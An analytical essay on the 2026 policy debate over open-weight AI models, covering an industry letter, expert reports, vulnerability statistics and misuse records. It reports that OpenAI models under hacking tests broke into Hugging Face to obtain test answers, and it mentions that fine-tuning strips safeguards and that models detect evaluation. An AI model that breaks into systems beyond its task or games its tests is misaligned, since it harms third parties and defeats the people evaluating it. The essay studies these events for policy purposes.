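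Casagrande thought much of the gain-of-function dispute came from different views of the "baseline acceptable risk". He recommended deciding in advance the highest tolerable risk for each level of laboratory containment, whatever the virus or experiment. A government could do something similar for open models by setting the largest increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic that it would accept from a release. To enforce that limit, the government would need an estimate of absolute risk, which Gryphon could not produce even for laboratories whose staff it could interview.

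## The 2026 dispute over open models that can attack and defend networks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so cybersecurity should provide better evidence about open models than rare epidemics can. A model that can find a flaw in a program helps both the developer who wants to repair it and the criminal who wants to exploit it. In July 2026, technology companies argued publicly about whether attackers or defenders gain more when such models have open weights.

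### The July letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter aimed at US policymakers, came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Four days earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, news emerged that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. CBS News later counted more than 70 companies behind the letter. By 3 August, the updated list on Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 names.

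Much of the letter is about familiar economic benefits, namely lower costs, more competition and control over data. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect and respond to attacks. They add that outsiders can examine an open model and improve its safeguards, while relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

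The letter gives no figures or incidents to support these claims. Defenders clearly need good models, but a closed provider can supply them. In June, after a government order led Anthropic to switch off two closed models, security researchers and company leaders protested that the restrictions were harming defenders (*Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban*, The Independent, 2026). To make the case for open weights, the signatories would also have to show that some defenders can't get a suitable closed model or can't use it when they need it.

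Some signatories had unusually good access to closed models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists eleven partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. Eight of them signed the letter, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. They may have found that privileged access to a closed model was not enough, but several also had commercial reasons to sign because they sell chips, computing or services to people who run open models.

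Commercial interest doesn't explain every signature. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a leading closed model. Google and OpenAI do, and both signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models. Signing the letter is compatible with that warning, because the letter acknowledges the risks and commits its signatories to very little.

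### Anthropic's reply and its critics

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a response on 27 July stating that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead limit China's access to advanced chips, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

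Amodei disagrees with the letter about security. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories said that defenders need comparable models, not that defenders always gain more. Amodei's example is from biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while developing a defence takes years. The signatories were writing about computer networks, so each side could be right about its own example.

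Rivals suspected other motives. The Next Web quoted one who said that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denies that this is his aim. He does not say what should happen to an open model that fails the tests he proposes. If nobody may publish such a model, mandatory testing would in effect ban the most capable open models.

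Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from the following month, similarly observes that Amodei praised only models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. That forecast may have been too slow, since Anthropic's researchers later found that the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. The essay is neutral on a ban for now. Its author expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage with open models, after which governments will panic and ban them, and he would rather wait than spend political capital on a fight he expects to lose. But a ban after the first disaster could only stop new releases, not recall the weights that caused it.

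Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a security commentary from June, starts from the same expectation but reaches a different conclusion. It says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a highly capable hacking model on their desk, and should concentrate on stronger defences instead of guardrails and export bans. It also argues that a provider can't distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing the user's intent, a problem Hugging Face ran into a few weeks later.

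### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent into part of the company's systems. To work out what the agent had done, staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. According to CBS News, these models included Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Because the model ran on the company's own machines, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log stayed within the company.

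At that point Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of these models, which were set to refuse less than usual, and they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

The single case of Hugging Face shows that the safeguards on closed models can block a genuine defender in an emergency, and that an open model can do the work instead. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much harm the open model prevented. Hugging Face was also an unusual victim, with its own hardware, expert staff and a business built on open models.

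A closed model might have analysed the log if Hugging Face had already enrolled in a trusted-access programme, though the company would still have had to send the log to an outside provider. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme, and Anthropic has a similar scheme that relaxes some restrictions for approved security professionals. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own systems before an attack.

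The case only partly supports the claim that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by several months. It was still good enough for this job because it was available and did not refuse. Stopping an attack in progress, or finding flaws before the attacker does, might require a stronger model.

The incident is also evidence that open models could be dangerous. OpenAI's models were closed, but they ran with reduced refusals, much as anyone can run an open model after removing its safeguards. If someone published an equally capable model, a criminal could deliberately use it to attack a company.

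### When publication helps the defender

The offence–defence balance is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, applied the idea to the publication of AI research. They were responding to the argument over OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. People on both sides of that argument had borrowed ideas from computer security, where researchers usually warn a software maker about a flaw and later make it public. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those ideas also worked for AI.

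Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

They ask the same two questions about defenders, and then whether enough people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere. By these tests, software flaws are relatively easy to defend against. A developer can often write a repair within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete solution was to replace the locks. Many harmful uses of AI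 are also hard to fix, because they exploit human habits. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and a software update can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. A model that finds software flaws falls between the two fields. The last column of this table applies their questions to such a model, which they did not discuss.

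| Question | One published software flaw | Published weights of a model that finds flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have had it anyway? | Often, because others can find the same flaw | Only if they can train, steal or trick a similar model, or already have an open one |
| Can defenders solve the problem? | Usually, with one repair | One flaw at a time, and there may be thousands |
| Does the solution reach everyone? | Often, by automatic update | The same, except for neglected or unsupported devices |

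The number of flaws makes the speed of repair crucial. Suppose that a closed model can find 100 serious flaws in a program, and that an equally capable open model will appear some months later. If the developers start work at once,

flaws left = 100 − repairs per month × months of lead

At ten repairs a month, 60 flaws remain after four months and 30 after seven. At 30 repairs a month, none remain after either period. Open weights shorten the lead, but they could also speed up repairs if they let more developers search and fix their own code. Which effect is larger depends on how many of those developers, and how many attackers, could have used a closed model instead.

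Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, which keeps two developers from each counting their own release as harmless. Their analysis covers only security, and they say a publication could increase misuse and still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

### Flaws, attacks and repairs in 2026

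The figures for 2026 concern AI in general, and nobody has separated the effects of open and closed models. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs (public records of software flaws) for the year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted searches for flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

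This seems to favour defenders, who appear to be finding far more flaws than attackers use. A VulnCheck researcher drew that conclusion in July in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws known to have been found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. Counting all flaws, attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025 in a report by The Next Web.

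The stable 1.4% share is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of flaws has doubled and so the number exploited has too. VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first half of the year and had added 1,363 by mid-November. The monthly rate rose from about 80 to more than 190, although a flaw can be listed long after it is first attacked. The median time from publication to first exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Even at 80 days, it is too early to know whether many of the flaws recorded in the autumn will be exploited.

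The share is also a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because the number of records has grown partly as more organisations gained the right to file them. The share also does not reflect damage, since one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than a thousand in obscure ones. Criminals do not report the flaws they find, so the 1,061 discoveries include only flaws that somebody reported and do not measure how much AI helps attackers.

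Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the figures in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found in total | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers and not yet marked as fixed | 4,866 |
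| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The 217 repairs are about 4% of the 5,276 distinct flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new repairs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported, on 30 November, that Anthropic had confirmed 629 repairs, though part of the increase may come from slow record-keeping.

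In some ways, the ledger makes the delay look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it misses the flaws that companies such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products. Some of the findings also need no repair. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, checked 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic also contributes to the delay, since by October its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

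Even so, Anthropic no longer assumes that a flaw will stay secret while maintainers work on it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because other people with AI models increasingly find the same ones. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, secrecy now protects less, which strengthens the case for disclosure. But disclosure helps defenders only if fixes arrive quickly, and some never will. Clubic describes a supermarket refrigeration controller whose maker stopped issuing fixes in March. VulnCheck recorded the first attempt to exploit the controller's flaws an hour and forty minutes after they were published.

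### What the misuse record misses

A simpler approach would be to count the crimes that people commit with each kind of model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that most documented criminal activity has involved closed models. One example is a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT until OpenAI disrupted it.

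OpenAI could report the network because it runs ChatGPT itself, whereas a developer whose model is downloaded and run elsewhere has no record of how people use it, as The Strategist explains. Hosting companies could look for misuse of the open models they run, but RUSI reviewed the documentation of five prominent hosts and found no description of a mandatory safety filter covering every prompt and answer.

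The Hugging Face case shows how much the record of which models attackers use depends on what providers disclose. Even with a log of more than 17,000 events, the victim couldn't tell whether the attacker was using an open or a closed model until OpenAI supplied the answer. If the attacker had been a criminal running an open model on a private machine, no provider would have come forward, and the model might have remained unknown.

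Suppose criminals misuse closed and open models 1,000 times each, and investigators learn of 20% of the cases involving closed models but only 1% of those involving open ones. Investigators will record 200 cases for closed models and 10 for open ones, so closed models will seem responsible for about 95% of the misuse when the true share is half.

Few recorded cases are therefore weak evidence of low harm. If investigators discover one in every thousand cases of open-model misuse, they have a 90% chance of finding none when there have been 100 cases and a 37% chance when there have been 1,000, so an empty record would barely help distinguish between those totals. Tying protections to "real and demonstrated harms", as the July letter's signatories want, would be lenient towards open models simply because their misuse is harder to demonstrate.

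The hidden harm may also be small. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* argues that cybercriminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, not when a new technology appears, so many may have had no reason to change their methods. Leading open models are also expensive to run, with RUSI estimating that the hardware for one costs at least £31,000 a month to rent. Smaller models are much cheaper to run but less capable.

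Evidence of misuse from outside closed providers' logs can point to open models instead. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) calls open models offenders' "tool of choice" for making synthetic child sexual abuse images, which investigators can examine directly. Hacking may not follow the same pattern.

Police could build such a record for other crimes by noting which models they find on seized computers. Security firms that investigate break-ins could report the attacker's model when they can identify it and count the cases when they can't. Hosting companies could publish how many accounts they check and how many they ban. Closed providers could measure how many real cases they miss by planting test accounts that imitate criminals. Outside testers can help too. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that Tech Against Terrorism found a model that an extremist had stripped of its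 safeguards and was selling as a chatbot.

With two separate sources, researchers could estimate the cases that neither has found:

estimated total = cases in list A × cases in list B ÷ cases in both

If police identify 40 criminals who used open models, hosting companies identify 50, and ten people are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200, of whom 120 are on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other. It would miss careful criminals who avoid hosting companies, so the true total could be higher.

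Investigators would still need to find out what each offender would have done without the open model, for example whether a fraudster used it only because OpenAI had banned his account.

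## What the international expert reports say and leave open

Legislators who find the individual studies inconclusive can turn to a few large reviews in which scientists from many countries summarise the evidence on AI. None of the reviews reaches a conclusion on whether publishing the weights of powerful models does more good than harm. One sentence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to doing so, and Concordia AI and Z.AI have repeated it without its qualifications.

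Governments started the series that report belongs to at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, two shorter updates later that year, and the second full report in February 2026. The United Nations set up its own scientific panel in 2025, which Bengio co-chairs. Researchers have also published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research.

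### How the wording changed

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists open-weight models among the topics the experts added after the interim version, so the comparison starts in January 2025. By then, according to the report, a "high-level consensus" had emerged that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk.

They cited three works for this consensus, which covered the method but not its results. When they applied the method to two harms, they found that the chatbots of 2023 added no significant risk of biological weapons, but that open image models had caused a significant increase in child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images. They had little to report on other harms because most research had not evaluated the marginal risk of open models.

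The opening summary of their chapter also omits a condition stated later, that a company or regulator must first decide how much total risk is tolerable. This is meant to avoid what Bengio calls a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases accumulate. Anyone who read only the summary would think experts had agreed to use marginal risk by itself.

On the benefits, the first report cites an estimate that a €1 billion investment in open-source software in the EU in 2018 had an economic impact of €65–95 billion. It suggests that open-weight AI might have a similar effect if developers released it under an open-source licence. Özcan and colleagues give the same range but attribute it to open-science initiatives. Neither version is an estimate of the value of open AI models. The first report also notes a large gap in the evidence on whether open release would increase or reduce competition,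 especially among the companies that develop the models.

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) reviews safeguards and risk management. It credits open-weight models with "significant benefits" for research, access and transparency, and does not mention marginal risk. Its main finding on open models is that techniques for reducing the risks "remain immature". For example, developers can train a model to unlearn dangerous knowledge, but a malicious user can reverse this by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples.

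In the second full report, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as "one approach", no longer as a consensus. They call it "complex in practice" because the effect of a release depends on its context, and they repeat the warning that small increases in risk add up. Their section on open models no longer includes the software figure or the question about competition. The main gap in the evidence now concerns whether technical measures can prevent misuse.

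The goal the reports set for policymakers also changed. In 2025 it was "trading off marginal risks with marginal benefits", which allows a large benefit to justify a larger risk. In 2026 it was securing the benefits "without significantly increasing risk", which limits risk however large the benefit. The 2026 report does not explain the change, which may only be in the wording.

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, has a one-page box on open-source AI. The panel writes more enthusiastically about open-source AI than the safety reports do, calling it "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape" with "wide-ranging societal benefits". Its examples from poorer countries include predicting crop yields and reading medical images at the point of care. At the end of the box, the panel warns that capable open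 models are "difficult to control" and that nobody can withdraw them after release. It wants bodies such as the UN to ensure that the drive for openness "is balanced against" the need for common safety benchmarks, but does not describe what a good balance would look like.

The panel rates developers' ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "almost none" for open ones. It also sees a "sovereignty advantage" in open weights, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot revoke access. The panel says it is important to address the safety gap between open and closed models as open ones reach dangerous capabilities.

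The panel closes with seven examples of areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". They include productivity, jobs and how much AI could help people cause a pandemic, but not whether the benefits of open models exceed the risks. Since these are only examples, the omission doesn't mean that the panel considers the question settled.

The Singapore Consensus instead sets out what researchers should study. Tse and colleagues describe it, the 2026 safety report and the UN report as all stressing the urgency of the risks "without undermining the societal benefits of open innovation". This fairly describes the UN panel's position, but Bengio and colleagues reversed the emphasis in 2026, wanting the benefits without a significant increase in risk.

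| Report | Marginal risk | Benefits against risks |
|---|---|---|
| First full report, January 2025 | "High-level consensus" on using it | "No single correct answer" |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Not mentioned | No comparison |
| Second full report, February 2026 | "One approach", but "complex in practice" | Benefits "may outweigh" the added risk, with two qualifications |
| UN Preliminary Report, July 2026 | Not mentioned | Openness should be "balanced against" safety needs |

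Similar statements in these reports do not independently confirm each other, because the reports share contributors. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN panel had contributed to the safety reports: Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir. The UN panel's box also cites the 2026 safety report.

### The nearest approach to a verdict

The sentence closest to a verdict is in section 3.4 of the 2026 report, where Bengio and colleagues list what open weights make possible and then write that "these benefits may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights openly". They limit this to models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous" and add that it depends on the decision-makers' risk tolerance.

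The claim covers only models that are not dangerous, which excludes most of the cases people argue about. Publishing a model that cannot help anyone do serious harm adds little risk, so even a modest benefit justifies it, and few opponents of open release would object. Bengio and colleagues do not compare benefits and risks for more capable models, so their claim does not imply that the benefits of those models fail to outweigh the risks.

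The reports also don't define "dangerous". A model can be too weak to help with a biological weapon and still cause a lot of harm, as open image generators have. The UN panel reports that people can fine-tune even small open models to be as persuasive as leading ones. Whether a model counts as dangerous therefore depends on which harms the decision-maker has in mind.

The second qualification, about risk tolerance, matters even for a model that seems harmless, because nobody can be sure that it is. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Officials who agree on how likely that is may still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

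### How the qualifications disappeared

Later in 2026, Tse and colleagues repeated the claim at the start of the benefits chapter in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework. They cite the 2026 report as stating that the benefits of openness "may outweigh the additional risk of releasing weights openly". They kept the word "may" but left out that the claim applies only to models that are not dangerous and depends on risk tolerance.

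In the next sentence, Tse and colleagues say that their framework deals with the case where this trade-off matters most, frontier open-weight models. They define these as models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the best available. Bengio and colleagues made the claim about models too weak to be dangerous, but Tse and colleagues use it to introduce a discussion of the strongest ones.

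The framework does not use the claim to justify any particular release. The same chapter ends by saying that the benefits alone do not determine whether a developer should publish a frontier model. The framework later acknowledges that people with different risk tolerance will reach different conclusions, and that small increases in risk can compound. It therefore includes the point about risk tolerance, but does not attach it to the claim it originally qualified.

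The omission could still mislead someone who reads only the chapter on benefits or quotes from it. They could reasonably believe that more than 100 experts found that the benefits of publishing frontier models may outweigh the risks, which the experts did not write. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and gains from that impression, but nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate. Tse and colleagues thank two of the 2026 report's writers, Stephen Casper and Kwan Yee Ng, for feedback on the framework, though the two may never have seen the sentence.

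### The reasons the authors give

The first stated reason for not reaching a verdict is missing evidence. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that researchers still struggle to test safeguards reliably, so it is uncertain how well safeguards work against real attacks. They also say in the Second Key Update that developers lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or linking a model's abilities to it.

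Timing made the shortage worse because the 2026 report covers evidence published before December 2025. It could not include the laboratory trial with novices, the AI Security Institute's tests of open models on cyber tasks, or anything from the July 2026 dispute over open weights. But some estimates already existed, including the 2025 forecasts of biological risk and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. Section 3.4 mentions the OpenAI test but gives no figure for total harm or total benefit.

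The experts' mandate is another stated reason. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the first report "does not recommend specific policies", and the later reports in the series use similar wording. The UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This explains why none of them tell governments to permit or restrict open release. Such a mandate would still allow an estimate of whether a release would add more harm than benefit, because making that estimate doesn't require recommending what to do about it.

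The reports also say that the answer depends on values. The 2025 report says there is "no single correct answer", because governments and institutions have different priorities and because models and release methods differ. The 2026 report refers more narrowly to risk tolerance, which better evidence cannot settle.

### Other possible reasons

The published documents also suggest reasons that the authors do not give for their silence on this question.

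One explanation is that the safety reports mainly cover risks. The 2025 report placed the benefits of general-purpose AI, "although they are vast", outside its scope, and noted that policymakers would have to consider both. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the report's Office of the Chair, likewise describes the second report's focus as identifying risks and evaluating ways to reduce them. A team with this remit is poorly placed to decide whether benefits exceed risks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the UN panel set out to assess opportunities as well as risks, and it gave no verdict either.

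Another possibility is that the writers disagreed. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, helped to write both full reports. So did Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 study was among those their paper criticised for not showing that open models added risk. All three could accept that benefits "may" outweigh risks for models that are not dangerous, but one of them might have rejected a stronger sentence. The 2025 report acknowledges that its writers disagree on several questions, "minor and major", but does not say whether openness was one of them.

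Review by government nominees may also have encouraged caution. More than 30 countries and international organisations, with differing interests, nominated experts to comment on the 2026 draft. The report's list of countries includes China, where companies publish many of the leading open models, but not the United States, which had nominated an expert for the first report. Companies on both sides of the argument, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face, also reviewed the draft.

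Under the published procedure, none of these reviewers has a veto. The nominees provide "technical feedback only", the writers decide what to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Reviewers can still influence a text because writers may avoid sentences they expect to have to defend, but nothing published shows whether that happened here.

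The UN panel's 40 members, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, according to the United Nations (2026). The report represents a broad consensus, and members need not endorse every point. Some come from countries with their own open models, including Russia, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, whose models the box on open-source AI mentions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report leaves unclear how the panel's independence "is understood, secured and demonstrated". Their criticism concerns the panel in general and is not evidence of pressure over open models.

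### What the authors do assert

In keeping with their mandate, Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but in 2026 they did give developers one firm instruction. To avoid catastrophic harm, they write, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". The evaluation should include the usual tests for closed models and additional tests that account for fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The UN panel is less direct, reporting that researchers "consistently advocate" safety evaluation before publication.

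A developer could run every test, find that the model is dangerous, release it anyway and still meet this requirement, because Bengio and colleagues do not say which results should prevent a release. They do suggest ways to reduce the risk, such as filtering harmful material from the training data, giving auditors full access before release, and releasing a model to progressively larger groups.

The 2025 report also identifies rules that would not work. A government can't enforce a requirement for robust watermarks on the output of open language models, because users can remove them. It also can't rely on technical restrictions on fine-tuning once the weights are public. Nobody can completely withdraw a published model, and Bengio points out that even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of its time, fits on a USB stick. These findings are useful to legislators whatever the balance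 of benefits and risks, because they rule out laws that would add costs for compliant developers but wouldn't stop criminals.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues raise but do not answer the question of whether open-weight models should face stricter legal requirements than closed ones or receive exemptions. They also say it is unclear who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open model to do harm.

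### Whether the restraint is right

There is a good case for withholding a verdict. The available estimates of harm and benefit are compatible with either a large gain or a large loss. Governments would treat a judgement from the UN panel or Bengio's team as settled science, and it would be hard to correct later. Qualifications are easily lost, as happened with the sentence that Tse and colleagues shortened, and a bolder sentence would probably be quoted and misused more. Scientists also have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. A team that took sides might lose the cooperation of governments that disagreed, and its influence on questions where the evidence is stronger.

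The expert reports give a reason against withholding a verdict on open models when they describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This applies with particular force to open weights, because nobody can recall them. The lack of a verdict also favours openness in practice, as with NTIA's neutral finding in 2024. Other researchers have gone further on similar evidence, including Özcan and colleagues, who would tie openness to demonstrated safety.

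Both reports include uncertain numbers on other subjects. The UN panel reports economic forecasts that range from AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold. The 2026 safety report includes scenarios for AI progress from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A similar range for the effects of open release would fit both reports' mandates. However, the reports summarise existing research, and economists had already published the forecasts that the panel used. Nobody had published comparable estimates of the net effect of openness, so the reports would have needed new ones.

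The reports were therefore right not to declare whether the benefits or the risks of open models are larger, but they could have given policymakers more help without doing so. The 2025 report's separate conclusions on biological weapons and sexual images were more useful than a general statement about models that are not dangerous, and the 2026 report could have extended that approach to fraud and hacking. The reports could also have shown how the decision changes with risk tolerance. For example, a government might learn that a release was acceptable only if it would tolerate an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic each year. It would still have to make the value judgement, but it would know how much risk it was accepting.
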